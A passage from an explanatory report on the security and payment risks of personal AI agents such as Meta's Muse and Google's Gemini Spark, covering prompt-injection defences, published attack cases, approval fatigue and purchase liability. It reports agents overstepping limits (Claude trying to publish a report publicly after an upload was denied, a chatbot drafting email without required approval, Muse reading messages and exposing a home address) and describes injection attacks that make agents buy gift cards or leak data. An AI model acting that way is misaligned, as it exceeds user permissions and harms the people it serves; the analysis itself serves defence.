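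Google says Spark limits its browsing to sites and actions relevant to the task, which resembles Chrome's design. It is less clear whether the critic also checks Spark's actions in the remote browser, or in Gmail through Google's own connection. A hijacked agent could do a lot of damage in Gmail without opening a web page.

### CaMeL

Chrome's critic draws partly on CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that separates an agent's plan from untrusted data. CaMeL goes further than Chrome because it does not rely on a model to judge whether an action looks right.

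One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. Suppose the user asks the agent to send her hotel dates to her sister Anna. The program might look like this:

```
booking = search_mail("hotel booking")
dates   = extract(booking, "arrival and departure dates")
anna    = find_contact("Anna")
send_mail(to=anna, text=dates)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. For the second line, it uses a separate model to read the email. This model has no tools and can only return the requested dates. If the search has found the burglar's newsletter, the hidden paragraph may fool this second model, but the model cannot send anything or add a line to the program. The worst it can do here is return the wrong dates, which would then go to Anna.

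The software also labels each piece of data with its origin and who may see it, and passes those labels on to anything derived from it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a set of rules. For example, if the user asks the agent to send the dates to "the address in Anna's last email", the address comes from a message that somebody could have forged. A rule could require the user's approval before the agent sends private data to an address from such a message, whatever the email says.

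In the revised version of its paper, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. An agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used a little under three times as much text, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

A loss of seven percentage points is small for protection that does not depend on a model noticing an attack. The loss could be greater for a personal agent, though, because people often want one to act on what their email says. For example, a request like "Do whatever the school is asking for" tells the planning model almost nothing about which steps to plan. Somebody also has to write the rules, and strict ones would produce many requests for approval. The guarantee covers only which actions the agent takes and where data goes, so a planted email could still make a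 summary wrong.

Google has not announced any product that uses the full design. Parker describes it as a partial inspiration for Chrome's critic, as does the more recent *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026). Both designs keep one model away from untrusted text, but Chrome's planner reads web pages and changes its plan as it goes, and the critic can misjudge an action. Google presumably accepted the weaker guarantee because no one can predict what an agent will find on the web.

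### Flaws found in Gemini's agent features in 2026

The most relevant flaw made public this year involved Gemini's voice assistant on Android. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes how an attacker could hijack the assistant through a message notification on the victim's phone. According to The Hacker News (2026), the message could arrive through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal or several other apps, and the attack needed no malicious software on the phone. The attacker could make Gemini open internet-connected windows, invent a message from the victim's boss, start a Zoom call or save false information in its long-term memory.

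Or Yair, who led the work, had also helped discover the calendar invitation attacks. Google strengthened Gemini after those attacks, but Yair found a way around the new defences. Google responded by improving the content classifiers on its servers, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*. Nasr and colleagues repeatedly got past defences like these classifiers, so a third way in would not be surprising.

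Another flaw allowed a malicious browser extension to take over the Gemini panel in Chrome. Adversa AI's *Google Workspace Gemini Agent Security Risks* lists it as CVE-2026-0628, its number in the public register of software flaws. Google fixed it with a Chrome update in January. Such an attack is harder to carry out than one by email because the attacker has to get the victim to install the extension. Chrome's critic was not built to deal with this kind of attack, because the extension interferes with the browser itself.

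Researchers at the security firm Varonis found a more serious weakness in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud product that companies use to build chatbots. According to SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026), someone with basic permission to edit one chatbot could insert code that read chat logs, stole credentials and potentially controlled every other chatbot in the same project. The attack was possible because the chatbots ran code in a shared environment. Google patched the weakness between April and June. Spark is a different product, but the case shows that when agents share a machine, an attack on one can spread to the others.

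### How Google's approach compares with Meta's

The table sets out what each company has disclosed.

| | Muse | Gemini Spark |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's machine | One virtual machine per user, with the agent in a container inside it | Dedicated virtual machines; Google describes a fresh one per task only for businesses |
| Passwords and tokens | The agent holds fake tokens, and separate software enters passwords | Chrome keeps saved passwords from the model; Google says the business version hides credentials from the agent |
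| Outgoing data | Sentinel reviews everything sent to the internet | Chrome limits sites and web addresses; the business version has a gateway |
| Planted instructions | Model training and classifiers | Model training and classifiers, plus a critic in Chrome |
| Top rewards for finding flaws | $300,000 for escaping the virtual machine, $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user | $20,000 for breaching the limits on agents in Chrome |

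Meta has published a fuller account of how it contains Muse than Google has for the consumer version of Spark. From Meta's account, a reader can work out what a hijacked Muse could and could not reach, at least on paper. Google's barriers may well be equally strong, since it has rented out isolated machines to strangers for years. Meta also offers much larger rewards for reported flaws, although the two companies pay for different kinds.

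Google's published design protects against sabotage better than Sentinel, whose limits tighten mainly when private data is involved. Chrome's critic compares every action with the user's goal, so it should also stop a malicious page from making the agent post an insulting review.

Outsiders know much more about how Muse fails than about how Spark does. Muse has a free tier and lets users read its files, and researchers and journalists found many faults in it within three months. Spark costs money and is not available in Britain or the European Economic Area, so fewer people can examine it. The flaws published this year in Google's agents were in other products. A prospective user can therefore infer very little from the published flaws about whether Spark is safer than Muse.

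Google already simulates attacks on its Workspace products with each defence on and off, so it could easily run the same tests on Spark. If it published the attacks' success rates, users could see how much the filters, the critic and the confirmations each contribute to Spark's security.

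## Do approval prompts and privacy settings protect users?

Meta and Google both rely partly on users to protect themselves. Users can refuse an approval request when it appears, or limit beforehand what the agent can access. Refusing works only if people notice a bad request among many ordinary ones, and studies from 2026 found that they often don't. Limiting access is more reliable, but the agent can then do less.

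### How an approval prompt works

When Muse tries to do something outside its VM, Sentinel first checks for an existing policy that authorises the action, according to SiliconANGLE. If it finds one, Muse goes ahead without a prompt. If not, Sentinel sends the user a notification. Emails and purchases normally trigger a notification. Google also has Spark ask before it submits web forms or changes the user's data. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Muse can buy through Stripe, through Shopify or by filling in a shop's web form, and that it shows an Allow or Deny request in all three cases.

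Sentinel sends the notification instead of the model, which matters if someone has hijacked the model. If the model relayed the question, a burglar's planted text could make it display "May I add your hotel dates to your calendar?" and then email the dates to the burglar once the user agreed. The text could also make the model report that the user had already agreed. A separate program can show the real recipient and take the answer directly from the user's tap.

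Sentinel cannot verify everything in the approval prompt, though. The model wrote the email that the user is approving, and it may have taken the address from a forged message. A request to send the dates to "Anna" could accurately describe what Muse will do even if the address belongs to an attacker. It is also unclear whether the model writes any of the explanation shown with the request.

Some approval prompts are too cryptic for users to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. A personal agent's request to open a long web address is about as hard to assess.

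Users can also narrow a permission. Someone who wants Muse to reorder groceries could allow one grocery order from one shop, up to a set amount, before the weekend. These limits rule out buying a gift card or spending the money at another shop, and they cap the possible loss. The expiry date keeps a forgotten permission from doing harm next year. Choosing "always allow" removes all these limits and also stops the prompts, because Sentinel then has a policy to match requests against.

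Denying an approval prompt usually blocks only the action in that prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to complete a task after a user denies a request. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt.

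### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts pay less attention to each one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. The consumer technology site Techlicious cites the 93% figure in its advice on Muse.

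A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 5 prompts in 100 are harmful and a user refuses 7, she may have refused all 5 harmful ones or none. Comparing rejection rates for different kinds of request is more informative. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of single requests, which suggests that they think harder about a whole task than about each step.

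The figure is also hard to apply to personal agents. Claude Code users may see hundreds of prompts a day, many of them about technical commands. Muse should ask less often, and a prompt like "Send this email to Anna?" is easier to understand. But most Claude Code users are developers with the training to judge what they approve, which a parent connecting a mailbox to Muse doesn't have.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to measure how often people miss dangerous requests. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six of the commands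 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. But the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, and practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time.

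Other people turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

#### A test with everyday tasks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to studying a personal agent. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

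One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant to decide. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
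| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. Their difference from the first group was statistically significant, but their difference from the second was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

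Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. For example, when the agent asked for permission to read private messages, 74% agreed, compared with 35% of the people who had to review every action. Yan's design cannot show why, but people who had set up rules may have assumed that the system was already protecting them. The few "never" rules worked as intended, blocking 31 excessive actions without a prompt.

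Fatigue alone cannot explain these results, because the whole session took about 11 minutes. Many of the excessive actions looked helpful, and some approvals were probably not mistakes. Nearly everyone, for example, let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The participants also had no real money or messages at risk, and Yan recruited some of the third group separately to even out the numbers. But people in all three groups reported a high level of control, including those who had let the most through, so users' confidence in their settings is poor evidence that the settings work.

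Researchers may also overestimate how carefully people decide at home. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a study of how people decide what data agents can access, describes priming participants with questions about privacy and warning them that the agent might collect unnecessary data. Muse and Spark users get no such reminder before each request.

### The case for fewer prompts

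Meta's executives told Axios that if Muse asked for approval of every small action, people would approve requests reflexively, which could undermine safety. Anthropic makes the same argument and has some evidence for it. Anthropic says the number of prompts fell by 84% when it confined Claude Code to a restricted part of the user's computer, where the agent could work freely but had no network access by default. Those prompts became unnecessary because the agent could no longer take the actions that had required approval.

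Replacing a person with an automatic reviewer is more debatable. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. However, users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic also says its automatic check catches only about 83% of "overeager" actions.

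Users may not know when a model is deciding for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Muse or Spark. Most either asked for permission constantly or relied on automatic review that users could barely see or control. With a permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and its explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who picked that setting would reasonably expect a prompt.

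Better selection of which actions need approval still leaves the decision to the user. Yan's automatic reviewer referred every excessive action to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Prompts might work better if they described the consequences of an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone, which would help a user see that giving her address to a stranger needs more thought than archiving a message.

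### Audit trails and consent given once

Meta says Muse keeps a full audit trail where users can check its past and planned actions. This helps with mistakes that a user can reverse, such as moving an email to the wrong folder. The list of planned actions could also prevent some harm if the user looks at it in time. In Matt Robb's case, the buyer drove half an hour to collect the keyboard, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, so an alert on Robb's phone when Muse sent the address might have let him cancel the visit. The audit trail was much less likely to help because he had to open it himself.

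A log of the agent's actions cannot recover leaked data, and the leak may not look suspicious in it. Anthropic points out that after a planted instruction has led an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The entry might read "Sent hotel dates to Anna", and to notice the leak the user would have to know that the address was not Anna's.

Consent given at setup has a different weakness, which is that the permission stays the same when circumstances change. Robb gave Muse permission to answer Marketplace messages before any buyer had written. Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that, a few days after the story became public, it was still unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had. If the second explanation is right, Robb's consent was valid under Meta's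 rules even though he had not meant to allow what Muse did.

A company that runs a remote tool can change what the tool does after the user has approved it, and the user may never see a second approval request.

Withdrawing consent does not erase the data an agent has already accessed. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says that an agent with access to a credit card can take in all its past transactions within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Stopping future access can also be difficult. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork could not revoke its access to a folder during a session, and that old sessions still had access when reopened.

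#### A dispute over Mac permissions

A setting may also cover only one of several routes to the same data. After Inc. columnist Jason Aten accused Muse of reading his private messages, Meta replied that Mac users must first turn on both Full Disk Access, which lets an app read protected files, and a connector for Apple's Messages app. Meta's David Singleton added that the user must confirm Full Disk Access in the Mac's own settings and that Muse then restarts, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026). He said these protections would hold even if Muse had a bug.

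Aten says Full Disk Access was off when Muse read his messages. Both accounts could be true. When Reuters and its partners later tested Muse on a Mac, it read Signal messages from the screen using accessibility and screen capture permissions, without needing Full Disk Access or a connector. This could explain how Muse read Aten's messages with Full Disk Access off, but nobody has confirmed it.

### What each setting protects against

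Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech, also quoted by Sataua, compared using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list". The risk depends on what access the user gives the agent, and each setting removes a different kind of access.

| Setting | Harm it prevents or limits | What can still go wrong | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mail | The agent sends or deletes email | It leaks what it reads by another route | Automatic replies and filing |
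| A separate mailbox for the agent | Theft of old correspondence and access to other accounts | Forwarded messages leak or contain an attack | Searches of the main mailbox |
| No financial connectors | Exposure of balances and transactions, and transfers | Bank emails and cards saved at shops remain | Budgeting help |
| Device permissions off | The agent reads apps the user never connected | Connected services are still exposed | Help with apps that have no connector |
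| A spending cap | Large losses | Losses up to the cap | Unattended large purchases |
| Regular memory review | False or planted notes affect later tasks | The agent acts on a note before the review | Time |
| Disconnecting unused services | Future access to them | The agent keeps what it has already saved | Very little |

Read-only mail access prevents the agent from emptying a mailbox, but the agent may still be able to send messages through a webmail site if the user has signed in to it in the agent's browser. Michael and Roesner found a similar problem in ChatGPT's agent mode, which had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail there freely.

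A separate mailbox does more to prevent theft, because the agent cannot reveal messages it never received. It may especially suit Spark users, since linking Google Workspace gives Spark access to Gmail, Calendar and Drive all at once. They would need a second Google account with its own access to Spark.

A spending cap works best when the bank or card company enforces it. With a prepaid card, for example, an agent cannot spend more than the balance. The cap should also limit total spending over a period, because a limit of £50 per purchase would still allow ten purchases of £49.

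Opting out of training restricts what Meta does with the data, but it doesn't change what the agent can access.

### One household, two setups

Suppose two parents with a nine-year-old want Muse to keep track of school emails, order groceries and plan holidays. It runs on the mother's account, and she has an Android phone.

In the permissive setup, she lets Muse read and send email from her main mailbox and connects her calendar, file storage and bank. Muse may reorder groceries and answer Marketplace buyers without an approval prompt, and it can read her phone's notifications.

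In the cautious setup, she creates a new mailbox and automatically forwards emails from the school, two airlines and a hotel site to it. Muse can read this mailbox and the family calendar but cannot change either. She approves each grocery order and pays with a prepaid card that holds £100. She keeps notification access off, does not connect the bank or file storage, and checks Muse's notes once a month.

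If she has received 20 emails a day for ten years, her main mailbox holds about 73,000 messages. At five forwarded emails a week, the new mailbox would receive about 260 in its first year. The table shows what an attacker who took over the agent could reach if Sentinel and the approval prompts also failed.

| | Permissive setup | Cautious setup |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Ten years of correspondence | A few hundred messages from chosen senders |
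| Holiday dates | Yes | Yes |
| Home address | Yes | Yes, from the grocery account |
| The child's school details | Yes, from all past emails | Yes, from forwarded emails |
| Signal and WhatsApp messages | New ones that appear in notifications | No |
| Sending email in the mother's name | Yes | No |
| Money | Bank details, plus whatever the bank and shops allow | Up to £100 |

The cautious setup also makes the takeover harder. A burglar's garden newsletter would land in the main mailbox, which Muse cannot read. He would have to forge a message from the school or one of the travel companies that was convincing enough to be forwarded, or break into an account at one of them. If he succeeded, he could still learn where the house is and when it would be empty, because Muse needs those details to plan the holiday and have the groceries delivered. The family would have to book their own hotels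 to hide the dates as well.

The mother's cautious setup means Muse can't reply to the school, find the boiler's warranty or point out a strange charge on her bank account. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff describes letting Muse find an important message he had missed, draft a reply, edit it with him and send it. Muse couldn't have done this in the cautious setup because it wouldn't have seen the message.

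She could get this back by giving Muse read-only access to her main mailbox and sending the replies herself. But Muse could then read the ten years of correspondence again, as well as the burglar's newsletter. Her other restrictions, leaving the bank unconnected and notifications off, would not affect school emails, groceries or holidays, so she has little reason to lift them.

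## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

A prepaid card limits how much a family can lose to an agent's mistake, but it does not determine who bears the loss. That depends largely on whether the law treats the user as having authorised the purchase. Lawmakers wrote most payment rules with human buyers and thieves in mind, so the rules fit some agent purchases badly.

### How Muse pays

American users can connect Muse to Link, Stripe's digital wallet. According to Stripe, more than 1 million businesses accept Link, and Muse can check out there with the user's saved payment method. For other shops, Link issues a single-use card. Either way, the user approves the total in the chat.

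Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes how an agent pays through Link. The agent creates a "spend request" for a specific amount at a specific seller, the customer approves it, and Link returns a payment credential that works once. Link requires biometric authentication, such as a fingerprint, for each request and does not accept a password. When a customer disconnects an agent, its outstanding requests and cards expire.

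These steps keep the card number safe even if a criminal breaks into a shop's database. But the payment still goes through when the agent has chosen the wrong product, as long as the seller and the amount match what the user approved.

Some of Link's purchase protections may help when an agent makes a bad choice. Meta lists cover for damaged or lost items, price drops, returns without a fee and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. Users can also ask Link for a refund or file a dispute over a purchase by a connected agent. Link may contact the shop first, and it refuses requests where it finds evidence that the customer committed fraud or abused refunds.

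### How Gemini pays

Google describes several ways to pay, and it is not always clear which apply to Spark. The user confirms each Spark purchase and may have to type in the card details. A member of the Spark team told VentureBeat that they thought of it as "giving a teenager their first debit card", with limits that Google would adjust over the year.

On 17 November 2026, Google made a similar "task mode" in the Gemini app free in six countries, including the United States and India. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the payment features would start in the United States and that the app had more than 1 billion monthly users. Users can set a hard spending cap and keep their card's points and purchase protections, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026). Gemini pays with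 a token that replaces the card number. Google developed the token with American Express, Mastercard and Visa.

Google Pay has its own agent checkout for selected American shops. It buys only if the final price is no higher than the total the user confirmed. This limit does not depend on the model's judgement, but no such limit can detect whether the agent picked the right item. If the agent picked the wrong one, Google tells the buyer to contact the shop. If the shop refuses a refund it owes, the buyer can ask their bank to reverse the charge, according to Google's *Pay on an app or website*.

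Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, which also covers Spark, states that users are responsible for Gemini's actions, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". It warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission or order the wrong quantity. This wording may help Google resist a user's demand for compensation, but it does not remove the user's legal rights against their bank.

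A new "Agents" page in Google Wallet lists purchases made through Gemini. In *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*, Rao and AssembleDebug (2026) found that the page worked on the web and on iPhones, but not yet in the Android app. The list is useful because many refund rights depend on reporting a problem quickly.

### Signed records of consent

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know that a real customer agreed to it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, addresses this with "mandates", digitally signed records of what the user authorised. The user's device signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed the price since the record was signed.

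As Google first described it, AP2 uses three kinds of mandate:

- An **intent mandate** sets the rules for a purchase, such as one concert ticket for no more than $150.
- A **cart mandate** records the exact items, seller and price.
- A **payment mandate** tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

If the user is present, they sign the cart. If tickets go on sale while they are asleep, the agent can create the cart under rules they signed in advance, as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* explains. Google has since handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops open standards.

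The card networks have related schemes. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokenised versions of their users' chosen cards, so that users keep their rewards. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify that Visa recognises a visiting agent, which helps the shop tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot.

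A token hides the card number and a mandate provides evidence of consent, but neither shows that the agent understood the request. If the agent buys two tickets to the wrong concert, the signed cart is still valid. The mandate may even weaken the user's position in a dispute, because the shop can produce a precise record of the user agreeing to the purchase.

An intent mandate with loose limits also gives the user less protection. If it allows "anything I need for the trip, up to $2,000", an attacker who hijacks the agent could spend the whole amount without violating the mandate.

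### Three ways to lose $400

Suppose an American user has connected a card to an agent, and $400 leaves her account for something she did not want. Her chances of getting the money back depend on how that happened.

#### The agent misreads the request

She asks for a child's bicycle with 20-inch wheels. The agent orders one with 24-inch wheels, and she approves the $400 total without noticing.

The shop has delivered what the agent ordered. Her bank will probably treat the payment as authorised because she approved it, and she has no strong claim that the bicycle differs from its description. Her best options are the shop's return policy and, if she paid through Link and the purchase is eligible, Link's return guarantee. If the shop sells the bicycle as non-returnable and no guarantee applies, she bears the loss.

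She might be little better off if the agent had bought the bicycle without asking her to approve the purchase. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a credit card charge is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. She gave the agent her card and told it to buy a bicycle, and she received one. Nearly every American state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract for its user even if no person reviewed the terms.

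#### A hidden instruction makes the agent buy

A user asks her agent to compare bicycles. A product review contains hidden instructions for the agent to buy a $400 gift card and email the code to an attacker.

If she approves the purchase, perhaps because the shop's name looks familiar, the bank has good evidence that she authorised it. The shop also did what it was paid to do. None of the protections Meta lists for Link specifically covers fraud, and a gift card can't be returned once someone has spent it.

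The law is least settled if she never saw a request, for example because she had allowed purchases of up to $500 in advance. She received no benefit, which supports her claim. But the bank could argue that she gave the agent general authority to make purchases, and that the shop had no way to know someone had tricked the agent.

For debit cards, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally does not protect people from transfers made by a person to whom they gave their card or login, unless they have told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary on the rules makes an exception when someone obtained that access by fraud. But here the user willingly gave the agent access, and the attacker deceived the agent rather than the user. It is also unclear whether software counts as a "person" under these rules.

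She could try to recover the money from the agent's maker by arguing that the product was defective, but she would have to deal with the company's terms and prove what happened inside its system. Few people would hire a lawyer over $400. In practice, she would probably get her money back only if her bank chose to refund her as a courtesy.

#### A thief takes over the account

A thief steals her login and has the agent buy a $400 phone for delivery to another address.

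She is in the strongest position here because the thief had no authority and she received nothing. Federal law limits her liability on a credit card to $50, and Visa and Mastercard generally promise to charge cardholders nothing. To hold her liable, the bank has to prove that she authorised the payment.

The legal limit on liability is weaker for debit cards. She may be liable for up to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her card or login, and up to $500 if she takes longer, so she could lose the whole $400. If she doesn't report a theft within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it, she may also have to bear later losses that a report would have prevented.

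Card network rules then divide the rest of the loss between the bank and the shop. For online fraud, the shop usually pays, but the bank usually pays if the buyer went through an approved security check. Link's fingerprint requirement should make this theft difficult, but a thief who got past it would leave a record that looked like her consent and would count against her in any dispute.

### How the answers differ in Britain

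British buyers have a much better remedy for the wrong bicycle. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, although they may have to pay for the return. The right does not cover some purchases an agent might make, such as custom-made goods and hotel bookings for particular dates.

If a thief made the purchase, the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day. It can charge a customer up to £35 for some unauthorised payments, but generally nothing for online shopping unless the customer acted fraudulently.

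Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act also makes a credit card company jointly responsible when a seller breaks the contract or misdescribes an item costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. This would help if the shop sent a broken bicycle, but not if the agent ordered the wrong size. The protection may not apply when another company handles the payment between the card company and the shop, as some digital wallets do.

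When a hidden instruction causes the purchase, deciding who pays is as hard in Britain as in the United States. British banks must reimburse many people whom criminals trick into sending money, but only for bank transfers, not card payments. Link may not help either, because Stripe offers agent payments only to customers in the United States and Canada.

| What happened | US credit card | Protections Meta lists for Link | UK credit card |
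|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the request | The user, unless the shop accepts a return | The return guarantee may help | The user can usually cancel within 14 days |
| A hidden instruction made it buy | Unsettled; probably the user if she approved | None specifically for fraud | Unsettled; probably the user if she approved |
| A thief took over the account | Bank or shop, with at most $50 for the user | None specifically for fraud | Bank or shop |

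### How sellers steer shopping agents

A seller can also influence an agent without breaking the law or hiding instructions. The user receives a genuine product at the price she approved, so the rules on unauthorised payments do not apply, even if a better product was available for less.

Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market where AI agents shopped for customers and other agents represented businesses. In one setup, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 businesses, such as restaurants and home repair firms. The customer agents searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them and accepted an offer.

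The models tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A seller could exploit this with a faster server. In this test, the agents were no better than a human at patiently comparing offers, though many people would expect them to be.

The researchers also had businesses try to manipulate the customer agents with invented credentials, false claims of popularity and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, while some injections diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the malicious sellers. Both models are old, and newer ones are probably harder to fool with crude tricks. The preference for the first offer is more worrying because it appeared in every model tested, including those that resisted manipulation.

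Ordinary shop pages can influence agents too. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) introduced ABxLab, which changes one feature of a shopping site at a time, so any change in what the agent picks must come from that feature. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a later audit of how sellers influence AI shoppers, reports large and predictable shifts in agents' choices when ABxLab varied prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts.

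This is useful to sellers because agents are predictable. A shop can run the same model as its customers' agents, test thousands of versions of a product page on it, and keep the wording that sells best, which it can't easily do with one human customer. If millions of people use the same agent, that wording may work on all their agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues found that small changes to a product description, written to suit AI buyers, could substantially increase a seller's share of sales.

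Agents may also buy more than their users would. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites a benchmark that tested how well models could predict shoppers' next actions in 31,865 real shopping sessions. The best model that relied only on its prompt was right 11.86% of the time, and the models generally made more purchases than the people did. The accuracy figure covers every click, so it does not mean that agents buy the wrong product 88% of the time. But the results are a reason to doubt that a model can predict when its user would decide not to buy.

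Vague requests probably make this worse. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) studies agents that receive a description of the customer but no explicit budget, because people may delegate open-ended shopping that way. It also cites earlier experiments in which AI agents negotiated with each other and sometimes overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals. A user who asks for "a nice present for my sister" has set no limit for a mandate to enforce, so the seller has more room to influence the result.

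A better model would not fully protect users from a seller who lies. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market in which sellers know the true quality of their goods, while buyers see only the advertised quality, the price and signals such as the seller's reputation, and learn the true quality after paying. Human shoppers have the same problem, which is partly why reviews, guarantees and refunds exist. An agent that doesn't read the return terms gives up some of that protection.

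### Who the agent's maker earns money from

The agent's maker may have its own reasons to prefer one seller. Alexandr Wang told Axios that Meta might turn to commerce for revenue. If it does, it could take a cut of what Muse buys.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two kettles would suit the user equally well. One costs $40, and its seller pays Meta a 2% commission, or 80 cents. The other costs $50, and its seller pays 8%, or $4. If Muse chose the second, the user would pay $10 more so that Meta could earn another $3.20.

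Muse could come to favour expensive kettles without anyone at Meta telling it to, if the company tested several versions of the agent and kept the one that brought in the most revenue. A uniform 5% commission would reduce the problem but not remove it, because Meta would still earn more from expensive kettles. A fixed fee per purchase would remove that incentive but reward Meta for more frequent purchases.

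Price comparison websites have had this conflict for years, and many are still useful. Their users can see the other offers on the page, whereas someone who asks an agent to "just order a kettle" may see only one product and a button to approve it.

Google is in a similar position because it sells advertising to many of the shops that Gemini might buy from. VentureBeat notes that Vidhya Srinivasan, who presented AP2, leads Google's advertising and commerce teams. There is no evidence that either company's agent currently favours sellers who pay more. Meta could make such a bias easier to detect by showing its commission in the approval request, along with the cheapest comparable offer that Muse rejected.

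### Can a shop refuse to serve agents?

Amazon has tried to keep a shopping agent from Perplexity, an AI search company, off its site. The agent can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. The dispute became public in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Amazon argued that the agent broke computer hacking laws by entering its systems without permission.

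In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August, finding that Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of the laws it sued under, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It also said the ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

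Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Perplexity's agent may therefore shop on Amazon for now, but the court ruled only on a temporary ban, not on the whole case.

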